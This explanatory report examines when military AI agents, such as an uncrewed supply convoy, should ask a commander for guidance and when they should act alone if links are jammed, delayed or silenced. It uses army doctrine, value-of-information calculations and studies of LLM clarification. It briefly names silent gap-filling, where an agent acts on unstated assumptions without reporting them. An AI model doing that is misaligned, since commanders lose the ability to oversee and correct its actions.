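# When Military AI Agents Should Ask and When They Should Act if Communications Fail

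## Incomplete orders and commanders who cannot be reached

A military AI agent is software that carries out a commander's order by choosing and taking the steps itself. No order covers everything the agent will encounter, so it will eventually meet a gap, which is something the orders don't address that affects what it should do next. The agent can ask the commander, use an assumption the commander approved before the mission if one fits, or act on its own assumption without asking about the gap or reporting it (silent gap-filling).

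Asking usually takes little effort when the link works and the commander is attentive. In war, the enemy may jam the link, the commander may have ordered radio silence, or the answer may arrive too late to help. Armies faced this problem long before computers and wrote doctrine for it. That doctrine is the natural starting point for software too, though it depends on things that software may lack.

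### What military agents are and where they stand

Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, describes AI agents as programs that use machine learning to accomplish a user's tasks on their own. They often use a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, describes an agent as a model surrounded by a scaffolding of tools, memory and planning loops. The scaffolding gives the model the order and a description of the situation. The model writes the next step, then the scaffolding executes it and returns the result so the model can write the following step.

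Carrying out an order means turning a few sentences into a long chain of actions. A two-line order for a supply convoy might require reading the map, picking a road, starting the trucks and checking the lead truck's camera feed. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents working from incomplete instructions, defines a long-horizon workflow as a task that takes dozens to hundreds of actions and for which a human is available to help, though asking for help has drawbacks.

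A drone with onboard guidance can keep tracking a target after the link to its operator breaks, a use of AI that Daniels (2026) singles out in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*. Unlike a language-model agent, the drone's guidance software does not interpret written orders. Its designers decided in advance what it does when the link drops, so an omission is a situation they failed to foresee. Research on when agents ask and when they assume deals with agents that take instructions in words, so it applies only loosely to these drones. A truck can combine the two, with driving software that keeps it on the road and a language-model agent above that software to choose the road.

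In the US military, the clearest public examples of such agents work on computer networks. In April 2026, Army Cyber Command set up a team called Task Force Lexington to build agents for jobs such as data engineer and exploitation analyst. According to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026), the agents first train and operate in a sandbox sealed off from live systems. Human operators check their work and retrain them before letting them into the Army's part of the Defense Department network. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said in October that none had yet strayed and that his people were reducing the guardrails in steps.

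The same command has plans for offensive agents. Biddle obtained documents that the command sent to possible contractors about ECHOTRIBBLE, an early-stage programme for agents that would move through an adversary's systems on their own and "neutralize" targets, which could mean disabling or deleting them. According to Breaking Defense, Eubank told reporters that his command's biggest lesson was the need to decide how much risk to accept in using agents.

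The news on drones is mostly organisational. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of autonomous and robotic equipment across the services (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command does not exist yet. A memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for a first working capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), and the Pentagon still needs legislation from Congress. The command's approved mission covers large numbers of cheap unmanned systems and does not mention language-model agents. Under an order of 1 October, the Army is also to get its own Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (Scanlon, 2026, *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*).

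None of this amounts to a fleet of language-model agents running ground operations, but the U.S. Army's new warfighting guidance, *How the Army Fights* (2026), calls for equipping formations with robotics, autonomous systems and AI at scale. It also warns that constant observation and deadlier weapons leave less time for decisions, and so less time to ask questions.

### The supply convoy

Suppose an agent runs an uncrewed supply convoy with orders to arrive by 06:00 and to keep out of a certain village. The commander didn't say why the convoy must avoid the village. At 04:00 the agent finds that the only direct road that avoids the village is blocked.

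Two routes remain. The one through the village takes 80 minutes, and the convoy would arrive at 05:20. The detour takes four hours, and the convoy would arrive at 08:00, two hours late. The orders do not specify which requirement takes priority.

The convoy can set off through the village as late as 04:40 and still arrive on time, so the agent can wait up to 40 minutes for an answer without losing either option. But each minute of waiting makes the convoy arrive a minute later by either road, and the detour would already make it late.

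The commander was not careless in leaving the two requirements unranked, because the convoy could meet both while the direct road was open. From 04:00 it could no longer meet both, and the commander had not specified which took priority.

### What doctrine expects when orders run out

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), the doctrine publication on how commanders direct their forces, lists a route becoming impassable among the things that upset a plan. Mission command means telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how. The reasoning is that no plan accounts for every possibility, no single person can keep up with all the decisions a battle demands, and the subordinate on the spot often sees the situation better than headquarters.

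The idea comes from the Prussian *Auftragstaktik*, or mission tactics. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, thought detailed plans lost their value after the first real encounter with the enemy, so he wanted commanders to issue only the most essential orders. American regulations of 1905 applied the same advice to slow communications. If an order would take so long to arrive that the situation might change, the commander sending it should leave out detailed instructions, stress the objective and leave the means open.

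This depends on the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state. It is meant to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits and they have no further orders. The U.S. Army wants it no longer than a brief paragraph, and clear enough for soldiers two levels down to remember. The intent also limits what subordinates may do on their own, since initiative counts as disciplined only within it.

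When orders no longer suit the situation, a subordinate who has time tries to reach the commander, describe the new situation and recommend a course of action. If the subordinate cannot get through, or would lose an opportunity by waiting, the Army requires the subordinate to depart from the orders. Before acting, the subordinate considers whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting the coordination of the wider operation, and whether the action furthers the higher commander's intent. A subordinate who is unsure whether to call or act should act if the intent allows it. After acting, the subordinate reports to the commander as soon as possible.

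A human officer in charge of the convoy would call headquarters at 04:00, describe the blocked road and recommend a route. If nobody answers, the officer has to depart from the orders, and the doctrine is less helpful here because both routes depart from them. The right choice depends on why the commander made the village rule. If the reason was mines on the village road, going that way could lose the whole load. If the commander only wanted to spare the villagers the noise of trucks at night, and the unit at the other end is short of ammunition, a two-hour delay would be a worse mistake than taking the village road.

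An officer might know which it was, because officers attend briefings, hear what neighbouring units are doing and get to know how their commander thinks. Mission command depends on this knowledge. The Army lists competence, mutual trust and shared understanding among the principles of mission command, and warns that shared understanding is lost unless people keep communicating. An agent may have only the two lines. In *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, Jensen and Kwon (2025) accept that a soldier could state the commander's intent to a machine, but only if the two share a set of contextual reference points. They want the Army to compile an inventory of these as data. Their condition is right, and the convoy agent as described does not meet it.

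Nichols is more confident. He argues that commanders should treat agents as subordinates, give them an intent and judge them by how they perform when cut off. His evidence is a hobby project in which dozens of agents look for underpriced computer hardware under his stated intent, including when he is unreachable. This is some evidence that agents can keep working towards a purpose without supervision, but little evidence of how they would act when the purpose behind one of their instructions is missing. A wrong guess in his project also leads only to a bad purchase. Nichols concedes that an agent, unlike a person, does not become answerable by receiving an order, so the commander has to own every authority and risk. Commanders are already responsible for what their human subordinates do, but those subordinates are also accountable to them.

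It would be easy to program an agent to ask its commander if it can, act within the commander's intent if it cannot, and report afterwards. Working out which actions fall within that intent is harder, and depends on information that the orders may not contain.

### Four kinds of gap

Pu and colleagues studied how agents failed on 33 tasks in a simulated software company and sorted the missing information into four kinds. Their examples come from office work, such as "Book a reasonable flight," which doesn't specify a budget. Military orders can easily omit the same kinds of information.

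| Kind of gap | What is unclear | A military order | What the agent cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The result to produce, or what counts as finished | "Support the company at the bridge." | Whether to bring ammunition or carry out the wounded |
| Constraint | Rules, limits or methods | "Stay well clear of the river." | How far is clear enough |
| Input | The source, file, system or tool to use | "Follow the latest minefield map." | Which of two maps, from two headquarters, to trust |
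| Context | Background knowledge needed to read the order | "Deliver to the battalion trains." | That "trains" are the unit's support vehicles and have nothing to do with railways |

Real gaps do not always fit in one row. The convoy's orders have a constraint gap, because they don't rank the two requirements, and a context gap, because they don't give the reason for the village rule. Filling the context gap might also fill the constraint gap, since an agent that knew about mines would hardly need to be told which requirement takes priority.

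Many omissions do no harm. Pu and colleagues sorted the omissions they studied by running agents several times on each incomplete task. They called an omission outcome-critical if the agents failed every time, divergent if the results varied from run to run, and benign if the agents reliably worked out what was missing. Only the first two kinds give an agent much reason to ask. A staff could try something similar in simulation to find out which omissions matter, since a commander cannot run the real mission several times.

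The study differs from the convoy case in when the gap appears, which affects how far its results apply. Pu and colleagues deleted pieces of a complete instruction before the agent started work, so a careful reader could have spotted the gap from the first step. The convoy's orders are sufficient at first, and the gap appears halfway along, when circumstances change. To find it, the agent has to notice that two requirements it could meet at 03:59 now conflict.

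When an agent fills a gap in its orders with a wrong assumption early on, the error tends to spread because later actions build on it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that spends 30 actions building a table by calendar quarters when the user meant fiscal quarters. One question at the second step would have prevented this. Such an error can be harder to undo in the field than in an office, since a convoy that has driven two hours down the wrong road has to drive back.

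### How links fail

Daniels advises US forces to assume that most future operations will take place with poor or no connectivity. Jamming, cyber attacks and anti-satellite weapons, among other things, can cause this. Communications are degraded when links are slow, intermittent or one-way, and denied when nothing can get through before the decision must be made. An agent that asks a question may still get an answer in time if communications are degraded, but not if they are denied.

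When communications are delayed, the agent can still ask, but the answer may come too late. The message may pass through several relays, or the commander may be asleep. If the convoy agent asks at 04:00 and gets an answer at 04:25, it can still take the village road and arrive on time, but not if the answer comes at 04:50. Even a prompt answer is based on the situation the agent described, which may have changed since. Pu and colleagues list this latency among the drawbacks of asking, along with the interruption to the human and the loss of trust that comes from too many questions.

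An intermittent link works only for short periods, perhaps when a satellite passes overhead or the lead truck tops a ridge. The agent can send a question during one period without knowing when the next will bring the reply, so a back-and-forth exchange is nearly impossible. If the message sets out the blocked road, the two routes, their times and a recommendation, the commander can answer in one word.

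A one-way link lets an agent receive messages or send them, but not both. An agent that can only receive can get new orders but cannot ask for them, and a commander who does not know that a road is blocked has no reason to send any. The Army encourages soldiers to report what they intend to do and then do it unless the commander forbids it. An agent that can only send can make that report, but it would not find out if the commander forbade the action.

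Under radio silence, the agent's own side has chosen not to transmit, although its equipment works. Transmissions give away positions, and according to the U.S. Army article *Adapting to Multi-Domain Battlefield*, controlling them can greatly reduce a unit's vulnerability to detection and targeting. *Training Your Unit on Spectrum*, a plan for company and battery commanders, distinguishes listening silence, in which radios only receive, from complete shutdown. In listening silence, the agent can still receive new orders, but to ask for them it would have to transmit, which would expose the convoy and perhaps also the headquarters when it replies. If the orders imposing silence don't state what would justify breaking it, the agent's instructions have a second gap in addition to the one it needs to ask about.

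An AI agent cannot ask its commander for guidance while communications are fully jammed. *ATP 3-12.3* (2023), the U.S. Army's manual on electromagnetic warfare, illustrates jamming that disrupts the link between an enemy command post and its companies, and an enemy can do the same to U.S. forces. Whether jamming counts as denial depends on when the decision is due as well as on the state of the radio link. Jamming from 04:00 to 05:00 denies communications for a decision due at 04:40, but it only delays a question about where to unload at the far end, which can wait until after 05:00.

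Forged messages differ from other communications failures because the link appears to work. The U.S. Army's *FM 24-33*, an older manual on protecting communications, uses "intrusion" for an enemy inserting signals into a friendly channel and "imitative electronic deception" for an enemy posing as a friendly station. Cryptographic authentication, which lets a receiver check who sent a message, allows the agent to discard most forgeries, as long as the enemy has not captured the keys. Without authentication, asking for instructions can be worse than staying silent. If the enemy is the one answering, the convoy agent would reveal its position and its two possible routes, then take the route the enemy recommends.

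## How much an answer is worth

A question to headquarters is worth sending only if the answer could change what the convoy does. If the agent would take the detour whatever the commander replied, the reply has no value for this decision. Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, showed how to calculate the value of information in *Information Value Theory* (1966). As an example, he worked out how much a construction company bidding for a contract should pay to learn the lowest competing bid before submitting its own.

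The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after an answer instead of before it. To calculate it, the agent lists the possible answers and finds the best action after each one. It averages the expected scores of those actions, giving more weight to likelier answers, and subtracts the expected score of the best action it could choose now:

Value of an answer = Σ P(*y*) × max EU(*a* | *y*) − max EU(*a*)

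Here *y* is a possible answer and P(*y*) is its probability. EU(*a*) is the expected score of action *a* given the agent's current beliefs, and EU(*a* | *y*) is its expected score after the agent hears *y*. "Max" means the score of the best available action. The agent should ask only if the value of the answer is greater than the score lost by asking.

### The convoy's choice in numbers

The convoy agent has to choose between the village road and the detour without knowing which requirement comes first. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.6 to the village rule and 0.4 to the deadline, and scores the outcomes like this:

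| Route | If the village rule comes first (0.6) | If the deadline comes first (0.4) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour, arriving at 08:00 | 80 | 40 | 64 |
| Village road, arriving at 05:20 | 0 | 100 | 40 |

If the village rule takes priority over the deadline, the detour obeys the rule but loses 20 points for lateness, and the village road scores zero, as it would if it were mined. If the deadline takes priority, the village road is exactly right and a two-hour delay does real damage.

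An agent that has to act now should take the detour, which is worth 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 = 64 points on average. Suppose instead that the commander answers at once and is always right. With probability 0.6 the convoy learns that the village rule comes first and takes the detour for 80 points. With probability 0.4 it learns that the deadline comes first and takes the village road for 100. Asking is then worth 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 100 = 88 points on average, so the answer is worth 88 − 64 = 24 points.

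The value of a perfect answer equals the expected regret of the best choice made without it. The detour is the right choice six times in ten. The other four times it scores 40 when the village road would have scored 100, a loss of 60 points. The expected regret is therefore 0.4 × 60, which is again 24.

An agent that is already fairly sure has less to gain:

| Probability that the village rule comes first | Best action now | Expected score now | With a perfect answer | Value of the answer |
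|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Detour | 78 | 81 | 3 |
| 0.80 | Detour | 72 | 84 | 12 |
| 0.60 | Detour | 64 | 88 | 24 |
| 0.43 | Detour, barely | 57 | 91 | 34 |
| 0.20 | Village road | 80 | 96 | 16 |

The value of an answer peaks near 0.43, where the two routes are almost equally good, rather than at 0.5, where the agent is most uncertain about the commander's priority. An agent that chose questions only to reduce its uncertainty would misplace this peak slightly, and could make much worse mistakes. For example, it might ask whether the commander made the village rule because of mines or disease. The answer would remove a lot of uncertainty, but the convoy would take the detour either way.

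*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent that asks when the answer should improve its result with one that asks when the answer should reduce its uncertainty. Both answered ambiguous questions using the same small language model, and a judge scored their answers from 0 to 1. The first agent reached its best score, 0.55, after an average of 5.6 clarifying questions. The second stayed just below 0.54, even when a generous limit let it ask about nine. The difference in score is small, so the main benefit was fewer questions, which is what an agent needs when its link is jammed or dangerous to use.

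### Answers that may be wrong

The 24 points are the value of a perfect answer, which the University of Illinois engineering course *ECE 307* compares to a clairvoyant's forecast. A real commander may misread the question or reply from an outdated map. Suppose the answer is right nine times in ten, whichever requirement really comes first.

The agent then hears "village rule" with probability 0.58, made up of 0.54 when that is true and 0.04 when it is false. After hearing it, the agent is 93% sure and takes the detour. It hears "deadline" with probability 0.42, is then 86% sure, and takes the village road. Adding up the four cases:

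0.54 × 80 + 0.04 × 40 + 0.36 × 100 + 0.06 × 0 = 80.8

The answer is now worth 16.8. An error rate of one in ten has reduced its value by almost a third, mostly because a wrong answer sometimes sends the convoy down the village road.

If the answer were right only two times in three, it would be worth nothing, because even after hearing "deadline" the agent would have no reason to prefer the village road. It could just as well take the detour without asking. If the agent starts out 95% sure of the village rule, even an answer that is right nine times in ten is worth nothing, because one contrary answer would not change its route.

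Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that an answer cannot be worth less than nothing, leaving aside what it takes to get it. The expected score of any single action, averaged over all the answers the agent might hear, is the same as it was before the question. The agent could therefore ignore the answer and be no worse off, and it gains if some answer would make a different action better. The proof assumes that the agent updates its beliefs correctly and that asking changes only what the agent knows, and both assumptions can fail in war.

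### The price of a transmission

The convoy has to transmit to ask a question, and the enemy may be listening. According to the U.S. Army article on emissions control, Russian forces in Ukraine have used direction finding to locate drone control stations and fire on them. The article advises units to transmit only when necessary. It also says tight limits on transmitting suit logistics better than attacks, because supply units need to make and coordinate fewer decisions. A supply convoy may therefore have to stay quiet.

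Suppose sending one message gives the enemy a 5% chance of finding and striking the convoy, and that a strike would lose 200 points, more than any mistake about the route. The expected loss from asking is then 0.05 × 200 = 10 points.

| Situation | Value of the answer | After the cost of asking | Should the agent ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for the village rule, perfect answer | 24 | 14 | Yes |
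| 0.6, answer right nine times in ten | 16.8 | 6.8 | Yes |
| 0.95, perfect answer | 3 | −7 | No |

Asking stops being worthwhile once the chance of a strike passes 12% in the first case, 8.4% in the second, and 1.5% in the third.

The convoy can also make asking less risky. The Army article recommends planning a message before sending it, using the lowest power that will reach the receiver, and using terrain or a directional antenna to hide the signal. One short message that sets out both routes is likely to be safer than a conversation.

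A fixed deduction for asking doesn't account for how the enemy might respond to what it learns. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations*, a game-theoretic paper, extends the classical theory to cases where gathering information changes how an opponent behaves. If asking lets the enemy hear the convoy and move towards the village, the village road might score 60 instead of 100 even when the deadline comes first. Acting after a perfect answer would then be worth 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 60 = 72, and the answer itself only 8, which is less than the 10 points lost by asking.

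### How language-model agents make the estimate

Orders don't state how likely each possible intention is, so *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model estimate a probability for each thing the user might want. The model also writes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no. For each question, it predicts how the user would reply under each possibility, updates its probabilities given that reply, and works out the best action. The agent subtracts a fixed penalty from each question's value and asks the question with the highest result. If no question's value exceeds the penalty, it acts.

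The researchers tested this in four settings with two models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a game of Twenty Questions, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals for a reward of 1. In a medical version, based on real conversations between doctors and patients, it had to identify one of 15 conditions for a reward of 10. In a flight task, it saw a user's five previous choices and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer. In a shopping task, it had to buy a product after the researchers removed details such as size or colour from the request.

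The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though Dong and colleagues had tuned the alternatives for each task and each penalty per question. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. On the two guessing games together, with GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per question, the method scored 14.14 and the best confidence threshold 11.49. Asking the maximum number of questions scored slightly higher, at 14.40, because careful selection matters little when the penalty is so small. At a penalty of 0.05, the method scored about 9.1 and the best fixed number of questions about 8.3.

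Confidence thresholds don't account for the stakes, as one pair of games shows. In the medical game, an agent with a 90% threshold would have stopped after nine questions with the wrong diagnosis, while the value-based agent continued to the thirteenth and got it right. In the animal game, where a correct guess earned a tenth as much, the value-based agent stopped after eight questions, while the threshold agent would have gone on to seventeen. Each question carried the same penalty in both games, so only the higher stakes justified asking more questions in the medical game.

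The two failures matter more for a convoy, because an agent's questions can attract artillery. Both came from the guessing games with Gemini, when the penalty for asking was highest. At a penalty of 0.10 per question, the method scored 1.38 and the best alternative 2.28. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. With accurate estimates, an agent following this rule should not, on average, do worse than one that never asks, because it asks only when it expects to gain more than the penalty. The model probably overestimated how much the answers would help.

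Dong and colleagues also assigned the same penalty to every question. But a second transmission from the same place may well be more dangerous than the first, since it gives the enemy another chance to take a bearing.

In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025) distinguish doubt that arises because the user may not have said what they want from doubt that arises because the model is unsure of its own predictions. Only the user can resolve the first kind, so an agent that mixes them up may ask questions that its commander can't usefully answer. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tackles a similar problem by prompting the model for separate figures for its confidence in its next action and its uncertainty about the request. For example, a convoy agent might be certain that it can drive the village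 road but quite unsure whether its commander wants it to take that road.

Suri and colleagues measure an agent's uncertainty about a request by looking at the inputs its software tools need. A tool for sending a convoy might need a destination, a departure time and a route. An input that the order specifies has a certainty of 1, and one left open with *n* possible values has a certainty of 1/*n*. The agent multiplies these figures to get its certainty about the whole command, then looks for the question that would raise it most. The method penalizes asking about the same thing again.

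Suri and colleagues tested the agent on 716 simulated tasks, including editing documents, controlling vehicles and booking travel. On ambiguous requests with the model GPT-4o, it got 59.7% of the tool commands right and asked 1.39 questions per task. The strongest alternative got 55.7% right with 2.56 questions. Even when requests left nothing out, the agent asked roughly one question per task. They also used the certainty figure to train a small model to recognise when to ask, use a tool, answer directly or decline. Its accuracy rose from 36.5% to 65.2%, compared with 55.0% after the same training without the figure.

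Counting possible values avoids having to ask a model how confident it is, but it leaves out information the convoy needs. With two possible routes, each gets a probability of one half, even if the rest of the order makes the village rule more likely to take priority. The method also rewards the agent for choosing the right command without considering how bad a wrong one would be, so a question about the route would look no more valuable than one about which of two radio channels to use on arrival. The two kinds of doubt are also harder to separate than they appear, because a language model still marks which values are unknown. If it fills in "village road" by itself, the method treats the route as completely certain.

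### Whether people ask this way

*Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) reports two online experiments testing whether people's questions roughly follow expected regret. If they do, a commander could expect an agent built on the same principle to ask at moments that make sense to a human.

In the first, 125 people read scenes such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there are. The bartender could list everything, list only the soft drinks or only the cocktails, or ask what the customer was in the mood for. Some scenes made the customer's taste fairly obvious and others didn't, and the menu had either four drinks or eight. With eight drinks, people chose the question more often when they were unsure of the customer's taste, but with four, they listed all the drinks instead of asking more often.

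Listing four drinks takes little effort and satisfies any customer, so the bartender's expected regret from not asking is low. The convoy would be in the same position if it had a third road that scored 85 whichever requirement came first. The value of a perfect answer would fall from 24 to 6, and the agent should take that road without transmitting.

The second experiment, with 120 people, used requests that were closer to military orders. A friend might say "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. A mistake meant something like opening the wrong cabinet in the low-stakes scenes, and something like breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer in the high-stakes scenes. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to ask, to act, or to do something else.

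Any uncertainty raised the rating for asking by about 20 points, but going from two possibilities to three added nothing. The rating for acting fell by about 26 points when uncertainty was introduced and a further 8 when a third possibility was added. Higher stakes raised the rating for asking by only about 4.5 points and lowered the rating for acting by about 6.6.

There is weaker support for the idea that people ask more as expected regret rises. When cabinets are equally likely, adding a third to the first two raises the chance of opening the wrong one from a half to two thirds. This also raises expected regret, but people were no readier to ask. Breaking down the wrong door is far worse than opening the wrong cabinet, yet this difference barely changed the ratings. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that people first use a soft threshold to decide whether they know enough to act, and only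 then compare the actions. That fits the results better than a question rate that climbs steadily with the possible loss.

Their mathematical model of expected regret fitted the bartender data better than versions that left out either the uncertainty or the cost of a long answer. They did not fit it to the second experiment because they had no common scale for comparing a tedious list with a broken door. They also did not vary the cost of asking, which is half of what the convoy must weigh. The experiments give some evidence that regret plays a part in people's decisions to ask, but little evidence of how people behave when asking is dangerous.

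### Where the calculation goes wrong

An agent can do the arithmetic correctly and still wrongly decide not to ask, because a mistaken input can make an answer seem less valuable than it is. Suppose the agent misreads the order and becomes 95% sure that the deadline comes first. It now expects 95 points from the village road and 99 with a perfect answer. An answer therefore seems to add only 4 points, while asking loses 10, so the agent drives through the village without asking. If the evidence really supported a probability of 0.6 for the village rule, the village road was worth only 40 points and asking was worth 78, after subtracting the 10 points for the transmission.

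Dong and colleagues tested how reliable their models' probabilities were by comparing them with how often the models' top guesses were right. The two matched reasonably well for animals and less well for medical diagnosis. Guessing what a commander means is probably more like diagnosis. A unit could run the same test in exercises by recording how confident the agent was in each interpretation of an order, then asking the commander what the order meant.

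The agent's probabilities don't have to be very precise. With the convoy's scores and a 10-point penalty for asking, an answer that is always right is worth asking for at any probability between about 0.13 and 0.83. If the answer is right nine times in ten, the range shrinks to 0.21 to 0.71. An agent that estimates 0.6 when it should estimate 0.5 will still ask. Estimating 0.95 instead of 0.6 is dangerous because the agent then won't ask when it should.

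Errors in the scores can be just as harmful. If the agent scores a late delivery as nearly harmless and gives the detour 80 points even when the deadline comes first, the value of a perfect answer drops from 24 to 8 and the agent stays silent. In Dong and colleagues' guessing games, the researchers fixed the rewards, but in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' question-answering test, the language model scored its own proposed answers against its own estimates of what the user wanted. A commander would be unwise to let the convoy agent set its own scores for lost trucks, late ammunition and harm to villagers. Before the mission, the staff should score at least the worst outcomes, on the same scale as the harm from being found.

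Both methods also evaluate only one question at a time. Two facts may settle a decision together even though neither is useful alone, and an agent that values them separately will ask for neither. Asking for both in one message avoids this and takes one transmission instead of two.

The calculation assigns zero probability to any possibility the agent has not thought of. For example, the commander might reply that engineers will reopen the direct road in ten minutes, or that a helicopter can take the most urgent ammunition. Neither is among the agent's two options, so the formula leaves out the value of possibly learning about them. The 24 points are therefore too low if headquarters knows of better options.

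The same problem is more serious when the agent doesn't notice the gap at all. If it reads the village rule as absolute, it gives that reading a probability of 1 and a question about priorities a value of 0, as if the commander had already answered. The experiments with language models provide little evidence about such cases. Dong and colleagues gave their agent the full list of animals and diseases, so it always knew what it was uncertain about. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had the model propose its own list of possible meanings, which is more realistic, but every request in their question-answering test was ambiguous.

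Ordinary software can detect some gaps. A program that compares each remaining route with the deadline and the forbidden areas would find at 04:00 that no route satisfies both, without inferring what the commander wants. It could then require the agent to consider both priorities before choosing a road. It would not help with an order to "stay well clear of the river" unless someone had specified a distance.

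## Whether to wait when the link is intermittent or time is short

The commander's answer about the two routes is worth 24 points to the convoy if it comes at once. Over an intermittent link it may take much longer, and the longer the convoy waits on the road, the more chances the enemy has to find it.

### The waiting rule

We can add time to the calculation by dividing the wait into equal periods. In each period, the answer arrives with probability *a*, and waiting loses *w* points. The answer's value of information is *V*. We assume for now that *a*, *w* and *V* stay constant over time.

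An agent that waits one more period gains *V* with probability *a* and loses *w* whether or not the answer comes. Waiting therefore pays only if

*a* × *V* > *w*

If no answer arrives, the agent begins the next period in the same position as before, so it should keep waiting if it was right to start. The answer takes 1/*a* periods to arrive on average, so an agent that waits until it arrives gains an average of *V* − *w*/*a*, which is positive under the same condition.

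Often there is a cut-off after which the answer is useless. With *n* periods left, the chance of an answer in time is 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ, and the expected gain is

(*V* − *w*/*a*) × [1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ]

The gain from waiting until a cut-off is the gain from unlimited waiting multiplied by the chance that the answer comes in time. A close cut-off makes the gain smaller but never turns it into a loss, so an agent with little time left should still wait if *a* × *V* exceeds *w*.

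### The convoy's wait in ten-minute periods

Suppose the convoy loses 3 points for every ten minutes it is halted, because it is exposed to the enemy. For simplicity, the scores for the two routes stay the same while it waits, although starting the detour later would do some further harm. With *V* = 24 and *w* = 3, the break-even chance of an answer is 3/24, or 0.125 per ten-minute period.

If the chance is 0.25, the answer takes four periods on average and the wait loses 12 points. After that loss, waiting is worth 76 points, compared with 64 for taking the detour at once.

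But the convoy can wait only until 04:40, which leaves four periods. The chance that all four pass without an answer is 0.75⁴, or 32%, so the agent has a 68% chance of getting an answer in time. The gain falls to 0.68 × 12, or about 8.2 points, and waiting is worth about 72.2. If no answer arrives by 04:40, the convoy takes the detour.

| Chance of an answer per period | Chance of an answer by 04:40 | Expected score, waiting until 04:40 at the latest | Expected score with no cut-off |
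|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 34% | 61.9 | 58 |
| 0.125 | 41% | 64 | 64 |
| 0.25 | 68% | 72.2 | 76 |
| 0.50 | 94% | 80.9 | 82 |
| 1.00 | 100% | 85 | 85 |

An agent that waits on a poor link loses about 2 points if it gives up at 04:40 and 6 if it never gives up. An agent will often have to guess how good its link is, and a cut-off gives it some protection if it guesses too high.

These figures leave out the danger of sending the question, which in the earlier example lost 10 points on average. At a 0.25 chance per period, asking and then waiting until 04:40 gains only 8.2 points, so the convoy should not transmit. But if it has already transmitted, it should wait, because it cannot recover the 10 points and each further period still gains more than it loses. An agent needs to compare the whole expected gain with the danger of the message before it transmits, and only *a* × *V* with *w* afterwards.

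### When latency is fatal

Suppose instead that artillery begins to hit the road where the convoy stands, and the agent loses 30 points for each ten-minute period it waits there. Even if a reply were certain to arrive within one period, the agent would gain 24 points and lose 30, so waiting for an answer isn't worthwhile at any value of *a*.

Latency is fatal when the loss during the shortest possible reply time is greater than the value of the answer. If halting loses the convoy 3 points a minute, an answer worth 24 points justifies a halt of up to eight minutes. If the commander could reply in two minutes, the halt would lose only 6 points and the question would be well worth asking. A faster link may help when latency is fatal, but greater reliability alone doesn't.

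The loss from waiting can change from one period to the next. In *Time-Critical Action*, Horvitz and Seiver (1997) distinguish urgency, where the loss grows with delay, from a deadline, where delay does little harm until a certain moment and then a great deal. The convoy faces both, since it loses 3 points per period and has a cut-off at 04:40. The deadline may also be uncertain, for example if an enemy patrol could close the village road at any moment.

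Horvitz and Seiver measure the harm of waiting as the expected value of the best action now minus the expected value of the best action later. They applied this measure to accident scenes, where paramedics must decide which casualties to move first, usually without a trauma surgeon present. Surgeons helped Horvitz and Seiver estimate how much patients with different injuries would lose by a delay. The loss also depends on what happens during the delay. A bleeding patient who receives fluids loses less by waiting than one who does not, and a convoy under trees probably loses less than one in the open. The agent can therefore reduce *w* by choosing where to wait.

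Delay can also change which action is best when the wait ends. In *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (1991), Horvitz and Rutledge show that as an action loses value with time, the agent needs to be more confident that the action is right before taking it. With the original scores, the convoy should take the village road without an answer only if the chance that the deadline comes first is above 0.57. If approaching daylight cut the score for correctly choosing that road from 100 to 80, the threshold would rise to 0.67.

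### Thresholds for acting and asking

Researchers worked out much of this theory for office software. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that read a user's incoming email and offered to schedule meetings. For each message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this help, then either did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

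Each choice has one score if the user wants help and another if not, so its expected score is a straight line when plotted against the probability that the user wants help. Acting scores best when the user does want help and worst when the user doesn't. Asking falls in between, because a needless question annoys the user less than a needless appointment, but asking takes longer than acting when help is wanted. The lines cross at two thresholds. LookOut should leave the user alone below the lower threshold, ask between the two, and act above the upper one.

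The convoy has a similar range of probabilities where waiting is best, with the village road the best choice on one side of it and the detour on the other. A worse link narrows the range. Suppose the agent has already sent its question and loses 3 points for each period it waits. If the chance of an answer is 0.25 per period, waiting is best when the probability that the village rule comes first is between 0.15 and 0.80. If the chance is 0.125, the range shrinks to between 0.30 and 0.60. If the chance is below about 0.09, the range disappears, and the agent should act at once however unsure it is.

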